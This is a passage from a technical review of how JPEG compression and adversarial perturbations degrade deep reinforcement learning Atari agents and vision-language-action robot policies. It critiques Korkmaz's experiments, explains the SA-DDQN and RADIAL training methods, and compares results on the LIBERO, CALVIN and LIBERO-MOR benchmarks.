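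| JamesBond | 0.451 ± 0.231 | 0.884 ± 0.128 | 0.262 | 0.133 |
| Pong | 0.995 ± 0.014 | 0.962 ± 0.032 | 0.613 | 0.251 |
| Riverraid | 0.928 ± 0.030 | 0.803 ± 0.051 | 0.271 | 0.225 |
| TimePilot | 0.567 ± 0.159 | 0.578 ± 0.271 | 0.134 | 0.159 |

Compression artifacts severely reduced the agents' performance in most games, even though compression is not designed to target agents. In four of the five games, the artifacts did so at a smaller perceptual distance than the adversarial attack.

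The raw scores show more clearly which did more harm. Korkmaz does not list the clean scores, but they can be calculated from the impact formula if the minimum score is −21 in Pong and 0 in the other games.

| Game | Clean score (implied) | Under attack | Under artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | about 860 | 15 ± 2.5 | 17 ± 3.5 |
| JamesBond | about 520 | 285 ± 25 | 60 ± 18 |
| Pong | 21 | −20.8 ± 0.2 | −19.4 ± 0.4 |
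| Riverraid | about 15,200 | 1,168 ± 141 | 2,589 ± 390 |
| TimePilot | about 9,440 | 4,090 ± 348 | 3,980 ± 594 |

In JamesBond, compression did far more damage than the attack. The attack did more damage in Riverraid and slightly more in Pong. The other two games showed no real difference.

Korkmaz labels the ± figures in both tables as standard errors, and those on the impacts look large enough to account for most of the differences. But they don't match the standard errors on the raw scores. In BankHeist, a standard error of 3.5 points out of 860 corresponds to 0.004 in impact, but the table gives 0.013. In Pong, 0.43 points out of 42 corresponds to 0.010, but the table gives 0.032. Both table values are too large by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, as one would expect if they were standard deviations over ten runs. Not every row fits this pattern, but if this explanation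 is right, the JamesBond and Riverraid differences are more reliable than the ± figures on the impacts suggest.

The paper has other small slips, such as the impact of 0.803 printed for artifacts in Riverraid. The artifact score gives an impact of about 0.83 when compared with the baseline that most of the other Riverraid rows imply, so two digits may have been swapped. These slips don't change the general picture. A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't specify whether the ten runs used ten separately trained agents or ten games by one agent. Ten games by one agent would not show how much results vary between training runs, and that variation can be considerable.

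In BankHeist and Pong, compression artifacts and adversarial noise each remove almost all of the agent's score. When agents lose 98% of their points in both cases, we can learn little about which is more harmful. Milder versions might have shown a difference.

### What the perceptual distance leaves out

Korkmaz takes the smaller LPIPS distances as evidence that sensitive directions are abundant and that the field has paid too much attention to attacks. But the comparison is biased against the attack. The Carlini-Wagner search keeps the pixel change small under an $L_p$ norm, not under LPIPS, so its LPIPS distance does not measure the smallest perceptual change an attack needs.

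Some attacks do limit LPIPS, and Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) used one to test image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. Nobody seems to have run it on these Atari agents. Such an attack can choose any change within a given LPIPS distance, including those a JPEG encoder would make, so an ideal version would do at least as much harm as compression at the same distance.

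The attack also targets the agent's choice of action rather than its total reward, and switching actions may not lower the score. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that a stronger attack of this general kind sometimes raised the score. On the game Freeway, one agent scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under one, because it happened to find a route at least as good. An attack designed to minimize the total reward would probably have lowered JamesBond's score by more than half.

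LPIPS is an odd measure for Atari frames because its developers tuned it to human judgements of ordinary images. In JamesBond, Korkmaz multiplied every pixel value by 0.9 and added 20, which turns black into a visible dark grey. The LPIPS distance for this change was 0.011, a twelfth of the distance for compression artifacts, but the change had an impact of 0.913.

That brightness change was one of several alternatives to compression. Korkmaz also blurred the frames, rotated them by a few degrees, shifted them by a pixel or two and tilted their perspective slightly. At the strengths chosen, compression did the least damage of all seven conditions in Pong and Riverraid, counting the attack. Here are three of the alternatives beside it:

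| Impact | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression artifacts | 0.980 | 0.884 | 0.962 | 0.803 | 0.578 |
| Median blur | 0.979 | 0.635 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.589 |
| Shift by 1–2 pixels | 0.985 | 0.865 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.623 |
| Slight perspective change | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.624 |

The most informative result comes from shifting the picture. In JamesBond, a shift of one pixel in one direction cut the agent's score by 86.5%, though it removed almost no information. An Atari game always draws its scenery in exactly the same place, so an agent can learn to depend on exact pixel positions without losing any score in training. Much of the harm from compression may also come from unfamiliarity rather than lost information, in which case these agents would fail badly on almost any unfamiliar input. Testing this would require an agent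 trained on compressed frames, which the experiment does not include.

### The missing artifact strength

Korkmaz lists the setting used in each game for most of the other changes, such as a rotation of 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot, but not for compression artifacts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the agents failed at a quality level that a network engineer might well choose, such as 75, or at one too low for practical use, such as 5.

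The settings for the other changes also differ from game to game. If Korkmaz chose them by watching the agents' scores, the strength of each change depends partly on the agent, even though its direction does not. The same may apply to compression, whose LPIPS distance varies tenfold across the five games, although some of that variation must come from the games' different graphics.

The paper also does not specify whether compression came before or after preprocessing. An Atari screen is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and these agents see it shrunk to 84 by 84. An 8-by-8 block covers 0.19% of the original screen but 0.91% of the shrunken one, nearly five times as much of the scene.

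For small objects the order can decide whether they exist at all. Suppose a ball is two pixels wide and three high on the original screen, and shrinks to a single pixel 100 levels brighter than a flat background. By the DCT formula, one such pixel at position $(x,y)$ in its block contributes

$$F(u,v) = \frac{100}{4}\,C(u)\,C(v)\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

which is below 25 for every coefficient except the average, and only 12.5 for the average. At quality 10, the smallest step in the standard brightness table is 50. Every coefficient below 25 rounds to zero, so the ball disappears, leaving at most a slight change in the shade of the whole block. On the original screen the ball has six pixels, its coefficients can be about six times as large, and some of them usually survive.

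The published figures for Pong are compatible with two explanations. The agent may be unable to see the ball, in which case it would lose however it was trained, or it may see a slightly smudged ball, which it could learn to cope with.

### Energy in the frame and energy in the error

Korkmaz also compared the frequency content of the altered frames. For each frequency level $f$, the measure adds up the energy of all waves whose higher spatial frequency, vertical or horizontal, equals $f$:

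$$\mathcal{E}(f) = \sum_{\max\{u,v\}=f} |\mathcal{F}_s(u,v)|^2$$

On Riverraid frames, the attack raised the energy at high frequencies, and compression artifacts lowered it. Brightness and geometric changes mostly affected the low frequencies. Korkmaz argues from this that testing with attacks alone covers only a narrow part of what can go wrong, which seems right.

It would be a mistake, however, to read the result as showing that the attack is a high-frequency disturbance and compression a low-frequency one. The measure describes the altered frame, and the disturbance is the difference between the altered frame and the original. Let $F$ be one Fourier coefficient of the original and $E$ the change to it. The frame's energy at that frequency changes by

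$$|F+E|^2 - |F|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{Re}(\overline{F}E) + |E|^2.$$

If compression erases the wave, then $E = -F$. The frame loses energy $|F|^2$, but the error has the same amount of energy at the same high frequency. If an attack adds a wave unrelated to what was there, the first term averages out to zero and the frame gains about $|E|^2$. Compression can therefore cause a high-frequency disturbance by removing fine detail, as an attack can by adding it.

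A defence that filters out high frequencies might remove much of the attack's pattern, but it cannot restore the detail that the encoder discarded.

### SA-DDQN and RADIAL

Korkmaz next tested two kinds of adversarially trained agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed one of the two training methods in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They assume an adversary that can replace the agent's view of each state $s$ with any image in a permitted set $B(s)$, while the game continues from the true state. In their Atari experiments, $B(s)$ contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, or one brightness level.

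They prove that the adversary can lower the value of any state by at most

$$\alpha \max_{s}\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which measures from 0 to 1 how differently the policy acts on the two images. $R$ is the reward for a single step. The bound gives a reason to train an agent to act the same way on every permitted image, but is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two policies' discounted totals can differ by at most 200 times that reward. For a DQN agent, $D_{TV}$ is either 0 or 1, so a single frame on which the preferred action can change makes the bound useless.

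For DQN agents, Zhang and colleagues turn the idea into a penalty, and Korkmaz uses the double DQN version, *SA-DDQN* (SA for "state-adversarial"):

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*} Q_\theta(\hat s,a) - Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*),\; -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers on the clean frame. Suppose it prefers left, but on the worst permitted image it values left at 9.0 and right at 9.3. The penalty is 0.3, and training pushes the two values back into their original order. Once left leads by at least the small margin $c$ on every permitted image, the penalty stops affecting training. Searching every image in $B(s)$ is impossible, so the best-performing versions compute an upper limit on the penalty and minimize that.

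*RADIAL*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, refines this by asking how much a mistake would cost. It passes the whole range of permitted pixel values through the network to obtain a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ on each action's value. The penalty for a frame in which the agent took action $a$ is

$$\sum_{y} Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\cdot \max\Big(0,\; \overline{Q}(y) - \underline{Q}(a) + \tfrac12 Q_{\text{diff}}(y)\Big), \qquad Q_{\text{diff}}(y) = \max\big(0,\,Q(a)-Q(y)\big).$$

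Suppose an agent values left at 10, up at 9.9 and right at 8, with limits 0.8 above and below each value. For right, the bracket is 8.8 − 9.2 + 1 = 0.6, and the penalty is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. For up, the bracket is larger, 10.7 − 9.2 + 0.05 = 1.55, but the penalty is only 0.1 × 1.55 = 0.155. RADIAL training therefore mainly keeps left apart from right, because going up by mistake hardly matters.

Both methods work as intended. Oikarinen and colleagues attacked every frame with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and brings the image back within the limit after each one. The table shows average scores.

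| Game and agent | No attack | Limit of 1 level | Limit of 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, ordinary DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 |
| Pong, ordinary DQN | 21 | −21 | −20.85 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | −19.75 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Their results also give reason for caution about generalizing from DQN. An ordinary agent trained with a different algorithm, A3C, scored 1,109 on BankHeist without an attack and 1,102.5 under the one-level attack. Korkmaz's formula gives an impact of 0.006, compared with 0.978 for the ordinary DQN agent. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the difference to a slightly different network, with layers that ignore many small changes, and to more randomness in training. An agent's fragility can therefore depend a lot on details that were not intended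 as defences.

Compression errors in the cup block reached 17 levels at quality 10, far more than the permitted change of one level, and neither method provides guarantees for changes that large. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only perturbations with a bounded norm, name brightness and contrast as future work, and warn that words like "certified" can mislead people who do not know the limits.

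### Adversarially trained agents under compression

Korkmaz ran both kinds of agent on BankHeist and Pong, with the same settings as before. These are the impacts for compression and for three of the other changes:

| Change and game | Ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, BankHeist | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Compression, Pong | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur, BankHeist | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 |
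| Blur, Pong | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Brightness and contrast, BankHeist | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 |
| Brightness and contrast, Pong | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift, BankHeist | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift, Pong | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For compression, the ordinary agent did better in three of the four comparisons, but the margins are too small to mean much. In Pong, 0.962 corresponds to losing about 21 to 2, and 1.000 to losing 21 to 0. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN did slightly better than the ordinary agent. The table supports the claim that adversarial training gave no useful protection at this strength, but not the claim that it made things worse.

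Blur produced the only dramatic result, in the opposite direction from the others. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the ordinary BankHeist agent's score by 98.3% and the SA-DDQN agent's by 0.3%.

Korkmaz explains the failures of adversarial training by proposing that agents that learn to withstand high-frequency changes become more vulnerable to changes at other frequencies. This fits the brightness result in Pong only marginally, and it does not fit the blur and compression results together. The paper classes both blur and compression as high-frequency changes, and both remove fine detail, yet in BankHeist SA-DDQN withstood blur and collapsed under compression. JPEG's blocks and ripples have a spatial pattern that blur lacks, and this may matter more than the frequency band. Alternatively, the compression artifacts, whose strength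 the paper does not report, may just have been stronger.

The better evidence for the claim comes from curves in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the compression artifacts and of the changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, so that the agents did not all score near the minimum. Ordinary agents kept more of their score than adversarially trained ones over a wide range of strengths. Adding between 3.1 and 20 levels of brightness made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent's. The paper describes the same ordering for compression but gives no numbers, and it writes the strength as a parameter $\kappa$ without converting it to JPEG quality.

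Korkmaz's *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*, an earlier workshop version from 2021, plots results under compression artifacts for SA-DDQN and ordinary agents over ten episodes and reaches the same conclusion. The curves are reason to take the claim seriously, but they are not enough to determine at which compression qualities, or in which games, adversarial training would harm an agent that receives compressed video.

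### Where the sensitivity moves

Separate experiments by Korkmaz support part of the frequency explanation. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) computed minimal Carlini-Wagner perturbations for ordinary and SA-DDQN agents on RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. Each perturbation had to change the agent's preferred action while changing no pixel by a full level. The spectra, this time of the perturbations themselves, had a larger share of their energy at low frequencies for SA-DDQN agents than for ordinary ones, which matches what Yin and colleagues found for classifiers.

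The perturbations lay within the limit that SA-DDQN trains against, but this does not contradict its guarantee, which covers individual frames. Zhang and colleagues could certify 98.4% of their agent's actions on BankHeist and only 47.5% on RoadRunner. They certified all of its actions on Freeway, so the Freeway agent that Korkmaz attacked must have differed from theirs or been given frames that theirs had not.

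The same paper maps which pixels an agent depends on. It blacks out one pixel at a time and records

$$\mathcal{K}(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a_{ij}),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the action the agent prefers with pixel $(i,j)$ black. The result is how much value the agent gives up, by its own estimate on the intact frame. To measure how widely this dependence is spread, Korkmaz divides the map's $L_1$ norm by its $L_2$ norm. A map with $k$ equal entries and zeros elsewhere gives $\sqrt{k}$, so squaring the ratio gives a rough count of the pixels that matter:

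| Game | Ordinary agent | SA-DDQN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The SA-DDQN agents depended on far fewer of the 7,056 pixels. It is hard to guess whether this helps under compression. Depending on fewer pixels leaves fewer places where an error can do harm, but an agent that relies on four pixels is vulnerable if the encoder disturbs those four. Blacking out a pixel is also a much cruder change than JPEG usually makes.

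On RoadRunner, the pixels that the ordinary agent was sensitive to were in a part of the screen its character cannot reach. A person checking a compressed frame would look at the road and the character, and might approve a frame with damage to those pixels.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Results for adversarial training are more favourable in work on classifiers. Kireev and colleagues trained the same network in several ways, tested each version on the 15 standard corruptions, which include JPEG compression, and averaged the results over five severity levels.

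| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, limit per pixel | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ limit | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, approximate LPIPS limit | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| Random noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |

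The gain on CIFAR-10 depends on keeping the training perturbations small. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 8 points when perturbations were limited to one brightness level, as in SA-DDQN. With the more usual limit of eight levels, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. Strong adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, and the loss carries over to corrupted ones. Kireev and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers found no benefit because they tested ready-made networks trained with large limits.

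The benefit also extended to common corruptions, which change an image by roughly ten times the $L_2$ limit used in training. The small size of SA-DDQN's limit therefore does not by itself explain why its agents failed under compression.

The gain shrank to about one point on the larger ImageNet-100 photographs. Adding random noise to half the training images worked better on both datasets, but the comparison favors this method because three of the test corruptions are kinds of noise.

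These averages combine JPEG with fog, blur and many other corruptions. On CIFAR-10, $L_2$ adversarial training improved the average for each of four groups of corruptions, including the digital group, which contains JPEG. Yin and colleagues' JPEG results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this.

The exceptions are fog and contrast changes, where accuracy fell. Adversarial training handles contrast changes badly in classifiers and, over a range of strengths, in Atari agents, but the results for classifiers and agents conflict on JPEG compression.

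Several differences could account for the disagreement. Classifiers train on thousands of different photographs, whereas an Atari agent sees one game drawn the same way every time, and adversarial training does not add that variety. SA-DDQN and RADIAL can also train against calculated bounds that overstate the effect of a one-level change, so they may behave more like classifiers trained with a large perturbation limit. Kireev and colleagues chose their perturbation limits to do well on corruptions, while the Atari methods took theirs from the literature on attacks. An agent also works in a closed loop, where its actions affect its later inputs, whereas a classifier does not.

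No other group appears to have repeated the Atari compression experiments or published a reply to them. Korkmaz's *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues the line of work by examining whether certified adversarial training removes an agent's unreliable features, under both attacks and natural changes. Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2024, restates the compression curves but adds no new compression experiment.

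The second paper also repeats an earlier result. Random noise had almost no effect on SA-DDQN agents, with impacts of 0.02 to 0.06 on three games, while perturbations computed on an ordinary agent for the same game had impacts of 0.40 to 1.00 on the SA-DDQN agent. If sensitive directions are abundant, they are abundant among patterned changes to the image, and random noise rarely falls along one. Compression errors are patterned, so a designer who finds an agent robust to random noise has learned little about how it will handle JPEG compression.

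## What robot benchmarks find about compression

Korkmaz's Atari agents failed badly under compression, but each had learned from a single game that draws its scenery in the same place every time. Most current robot policies start from networks pretrained on millions of varied pictures, and they handle compression much better on the most popular set of simulated robot tasks. Many lose only a few percentage points, even at JPEG qualities lower than any engineer would choose. However, a few policies collapse, and on a second set of tasks two otherwise good policies lose more than half their performance.

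### How a corruption benchmark works

These tests are modeled on ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark for image classifiers. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage, which includes JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so there are 75 damaged copies of each ImageNet test photograph. Developers are not supposed to train on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with types of damage that are new to it.

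Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score for each one compares the network with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

If a network mislabels 40% of JPEG images on average and AlexNet mislabels 60%, the network scores 0.67. The main reported result is the mean score over all 15 corruptions.

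Michaelis and colleagues (2019) packaged the corruptions as a software library called imagecorruptions, which works on any image and adds four more corruptions. To test a robot policy, an experimenter uses the library to corrupt every frame the simulator sends to the policy, then counts the episodes in which the robot still completes its task. Running these episodes takes far longer than labelling photographs. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all 19 corruptions on one group of tasks but dropped glass blur from the others because it was too slow to compute at every step.

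Fu and colleagues used LIBERO, whose 40 standard tasks come in four suites of ten. In LIBERO-Spatial the robot picks up a black bowl from different places, and in LIBERO-Object it puts different groceries in a basket. LIBERO-Goal has varied short tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on a stove. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, consists mostly of two-part chores, such as putting two moka pots on the stove. They ran 500 episodes for each combination of suite, corruption and severity, so chance can move a success rate near 97% by about 1.5 points in either direction, and one near 50% by about 4.4.

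### What a severity level means

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate benchmark on the same tasks, with three levels of severity. Its JPEG qualities differ greatly from those usually given for ImageNet-C. The table also shows how wide the quantization steps are relative to those in the standard JPEG table, before they are capped at 255.

| Severity | ImageNet-C quality | Step width | LIBERO-MOR quality | Step width |
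|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.0× | 90 | 0.2× |
| 2 | 18 | 2.8× | 50 | 1.0× |
| 3 | 15 | 3.3× | 20 | 2.5× |
| 4 | 10 | 5.0× | – | – |
| 5 | 7 | 7.1× | – | – |

LIBERO-MOR's strongest JPEG setting falls between the first and second levels of ImageNet-C. Fu and colleagues tested only levels 3 to 5, so even their mildest compression is stronger than LIBERO-MOR's strongest. This comparison assumes the usual settings of the imagecorruptions library, which they name without listing its JPEG qualities. Of the qualities tested, only LIBERO-MOR's 90 is near the ROS default, which different sources give as 80 or 95. Neither benchmark specifies the chroma subsampling.

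Several well-known benchmarks leave out JPEG compression. The "sensor noise" category in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains four kinds of blur, plus fog. The later *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) reports results for the same five corruptions. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) blacks out frames or fills them with visual noise. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) uses damage such as black squares, black lines and Gaussian noise. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings rather than image quality. The best-known variants of DeepMind's Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, vary colours, backgrounds and camera positions.

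A policy described as robust to "visual corruption" or "sensor noise" may not have been tested on compressed images.

### JPEG on the LIBERO tasks

Fu and colleagues tested five policies, including OpenVLA and π0.5, which earlier sections covered. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, and VLA-Adapter is a small policy with half a billion parameters. StableVLA is their own modification of VLA-Adapter, designed to filter out visual disturbances. None of the five trained on the test corruptions in this experiment. The table shows success rates on clean frames and at the highest JPEG severity, presumably quality 7.

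| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.4 → 96.8% | 99.4 → 99.0% | 97.2 → 95.8% | 92.0 → 88.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6 → 92.6% | 98.4 → 91.8% | 96.8 → 97.2% | 94.4 → 83.8% |
| StableVLA | 96.2 → 94.4% | 98.8 → 97.4% | 98.0 → 96.8% | 93.6 → 73.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0 → 98.6% | 96.8 → 98.8% | 97.4 → 81.6% | 94.4 → 81.4% |
| OpenVLA | 80.0 → 56.6% | 69.6 → 5.8% | 74.0 → 45.0% | 55.5 → 4.2% |

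At this quality, the quantization steps are seven times as wide as in the standard table, and π0.5 loses an average of 1.8 points. Losses are generally largest on LIBERO-Long, where tasks are longer and the robot has to get more steps right. VLA-Adapter seems to do better on compressed frames than on clean ones in two suites. On LIBERO-Spatial, it also did better with mild noise, fog and changed contrast, so its clean score there is probably a little low.

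OpenVLA is the exception. At severity 3, its success rate had already fallen to 42.6% on LIBERO-Object and 31.8% on LIBERO-Long. Its vision encoder and language model can't fully explain this, because OpenVLA-OFT has the same ones. Unlike OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT predicts several actions at once, as continuous numbers, and receives a second view from a camera on the robot's wrist. Fei and colleagues' results on blur and fog suggest that the camera accounts for part of the gap. OpenVLA succeeded in 19.3% of those episodes, OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera in 51.4%, and OpenVLA-OFT with it in 76.7%. They did not run this comparison with JPEG.

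JPEG is also one of the milder corruptions in the set. These are averages over the four suites at severity 5, calculated from Fu and colleagues' results:

| Policy | Clean | JPEG | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97% | 95% | 31% | 0.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 91% | 40% | 26% |
| StableVLA | 97% | 91% | 54% | 24% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96% | 90% | 15% | 8% |
| OpenVLA | 70% | 28% | 0% | 0% |

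For π0.5, the success rate under this blur was between 0 and 1.6% in every suite. Severity 5 is an arbitrary label, so the table doesn't prove that blur is worse than JPEG in general. A plausible reason for the contrast is that blur weakens fine detail by the same proportion whether it is strong or faint, while JPEG's rounding erases weak coefficients and keeps strong ones. The outlines of bowls, drawers and grippers produce strong coefficients.

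The edge in the cup block used earlier was a jump of 60 brightness levels between two neighbouring pixels. Compression at quality 7 leaves 38 of those levels, by the same calculation as before, while the strongest defocus blur in LIBERO-MOR, with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, leaves 6. π0.5 failed all 200 episodes under that blur in Chen and colleagues' test.

Averages over many corruptions are weak evidence about compression, and one doubtful result can shift them substantially. Fu and colleagues report an average success rate of 87.2% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal at severity 3. That average includes a rate of 8.2% on brightened images, although the policy succeeded about 97% of the time on even brighter ones. If the 8.2% should be 98.2%, the average rises to 92.2%, and most of StableVLA's lead over π0.5 in this comparison disappears.

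### How much LIBERO depends on the image

A high success rate on compressed frames could mean that the policy copes well with damaged images, or that the task doesn't require much visual detail. There is good evidence that LIBERO tasks often don't require much.

*LIBERO-VPro* hid between a quarter and all of the target object at various stages of the episode. π0.5 still succeeded in 93.4% of episodes, compared with 97.2% normally. Success fell to 47.5% when the benchmark instead hid the gripper, or the area where the gripper touches an object or sets it down. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), policies made grasping motions for an object after researchers had removed it from the scene, and reached for its usual position after researchers had moved it.

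Fei and colleagues found the same behavior. Several policies performed well with extra objects on the table but failed when the target was in a new place. Policies still need some visual input, since replacing all camera images with black frames reduced success to nearly zero. They seem to use the cameras mainly to guide the gripper and to rely on memorized object positions.

If a policy can pick up a soup can without seeing it, JPEG blurring on the label won't matter much. A robot in a real kitchen has to find the can first, so LIBERO probably understates the harm from compression in tasks where the layout changes.

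### Why compression hurts more on CALVIN

CALVIN is another set of simulated tasks, in which a robot arm gets five instructions in a row, each only after it completes the one before. The score is the average number completed, from 0 to 5. Fu and colleagues trained VLA-Adapter and StableVLA for it and tested them in a room that was not in the training data.

Part of the drop in such a score comes from the way it is calculated, because one failure ends the sequence. If every instruction has the same probability $p$ of success, independently of the others, the expected score is

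$$p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the implied success rates below.

| Frames | VLA-Adapter, tasks completed | Implied success per task | StableVLA, tasks completed | Implied success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.14 | 94% | 4.17 | 94% |
| JPEG, severity 3 | 1.80 | 68% | 2.79 | 81% |
| JPEG, severity 4 | 1.14 | 54% | 2.42 | 77% |
| JPEG, severity 5 | 0.53 | 35% | 1.50 | 62% |

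The scoring exaggerates the damage, but a fall from 94% to 35% on single tasks is still far larger than any drop VLA-Adapter had under JPEG on LIBERO. Fu and colleagues don't investigate why.

At severity 5, frost on the image left VLA-Adapter with 3.37 completed tasks on CALVIN, most of its clean score, but only 8.2% success on LIBERO-Object. JPEG compression left it with 0.53 tasks on CALVIN and 98.8% success on LIBERO-Object. So CALVIN isn't harder under every corruption, which counts against the idea that its unfamiliar room leaves the policy with no margin for any further disturbance. Any explanation has to account for why JPEG in particular does so much harm on CALVIN.

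The training data might explain the difference between LIBERO and CALVIN. OpenVLA's developers trained on JPEG-compressed LIBERO frames. If these two policies learned from the same files, they were trained on some compressed images for LIBERO and perhaps none for CALVIN. However, Fu and colleagues don't specify how either dataset was stored, and light compression in training is poor preparation for JPEG quality 7.

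Image size is another possible explanation. CALVIN's standard wrist view is 84 by 84 pixels, while LIBERO views are commonly 256 by 256, so a JPEG block covers about nine times as much of the CALVIN image. This would matter if the frames were damaged before they were enlarged for the network, but the paper doesn't give the order.

The third candidate, that CALVIN requires finer control, has some indirect support. Fu and colleagues trained a version of StableVLA without the part that passes fine detail through to the policy. On clean LIBERO frames, its success rate was 96.3%, compared with 96.6% for the full version. On clean CALVIN frames, it completed 1.64 tasks, compared with 4.17. Fine detail therefore seems to matter much more on CALVIN than on LIBERO.

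The same stripped-down policy lost almost nothing to compression on CALVIN, completing 1.60, 1.55 and 1.54 tasks at the three JPEG severities. At the highest severity it completed about as many tasks as the full StableVLA and almost three times as many as VLA-Adapter. One would expect this if JPEG harms better policies by removing or distorting fine detail they depend on. The result doesn't prove that, because a weak policy may complete only the easiest tasks, which compression would be unlikely to spoil.

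Training a CALVIN policy on compressed frames would help show how much of the performance loss comes from unfamiliarity and how much from missing detail.

### LIBERO-MOR and the gap that isn't about JPEG

LIBERO-MOR has 22 perturbations, which affect the instructions, the robot's sense of its own position, its movements and the objects around it, as well as the images. Chen and colleagues ran seven policies on all 40 LIBERO tasks with five random seeds each, for a total of 93,800 episodes. Each success rate, for one policy, perturbation and severity, comes from 200 episodes, so chance can move a rate near 65% by six or seven points either way.

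Here are the results for six of the policies. The last column shows their success under moderate defocus blur with a standard deviation of 1.7 pixels.

| Policy | Clean | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 | Moderate blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
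| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 61.0% | 63.5% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 50.5% | 24.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |

The seventh, CogACT, succeeded in 63.5% of episodes at quality 50, compared with 94% on clean frames.

The apparent drop of more than 20 points for every policy with JPEG at quality 90 can't be an accurate measure of the effect of compression. Most people cannot distinguish such an image from the original, and Fu and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded at least 88.2% of the time at qualities far below 90.

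π0.5 performed about as well under other mild perturbations as it did with JPEG at quality 90. It succeeded in 74.0% of episodes with faint random noise of about 2.5 brightness levels, 74.0% with slightly altered shadows, 76.0% with small errors in its joint readings and 73.5% when the simulator dropped one movement in twenty. Since these perturbations have almost nothing in common, the clean episodes probably differ from most of the perturbed ones in some way other than the perturbations themselves.

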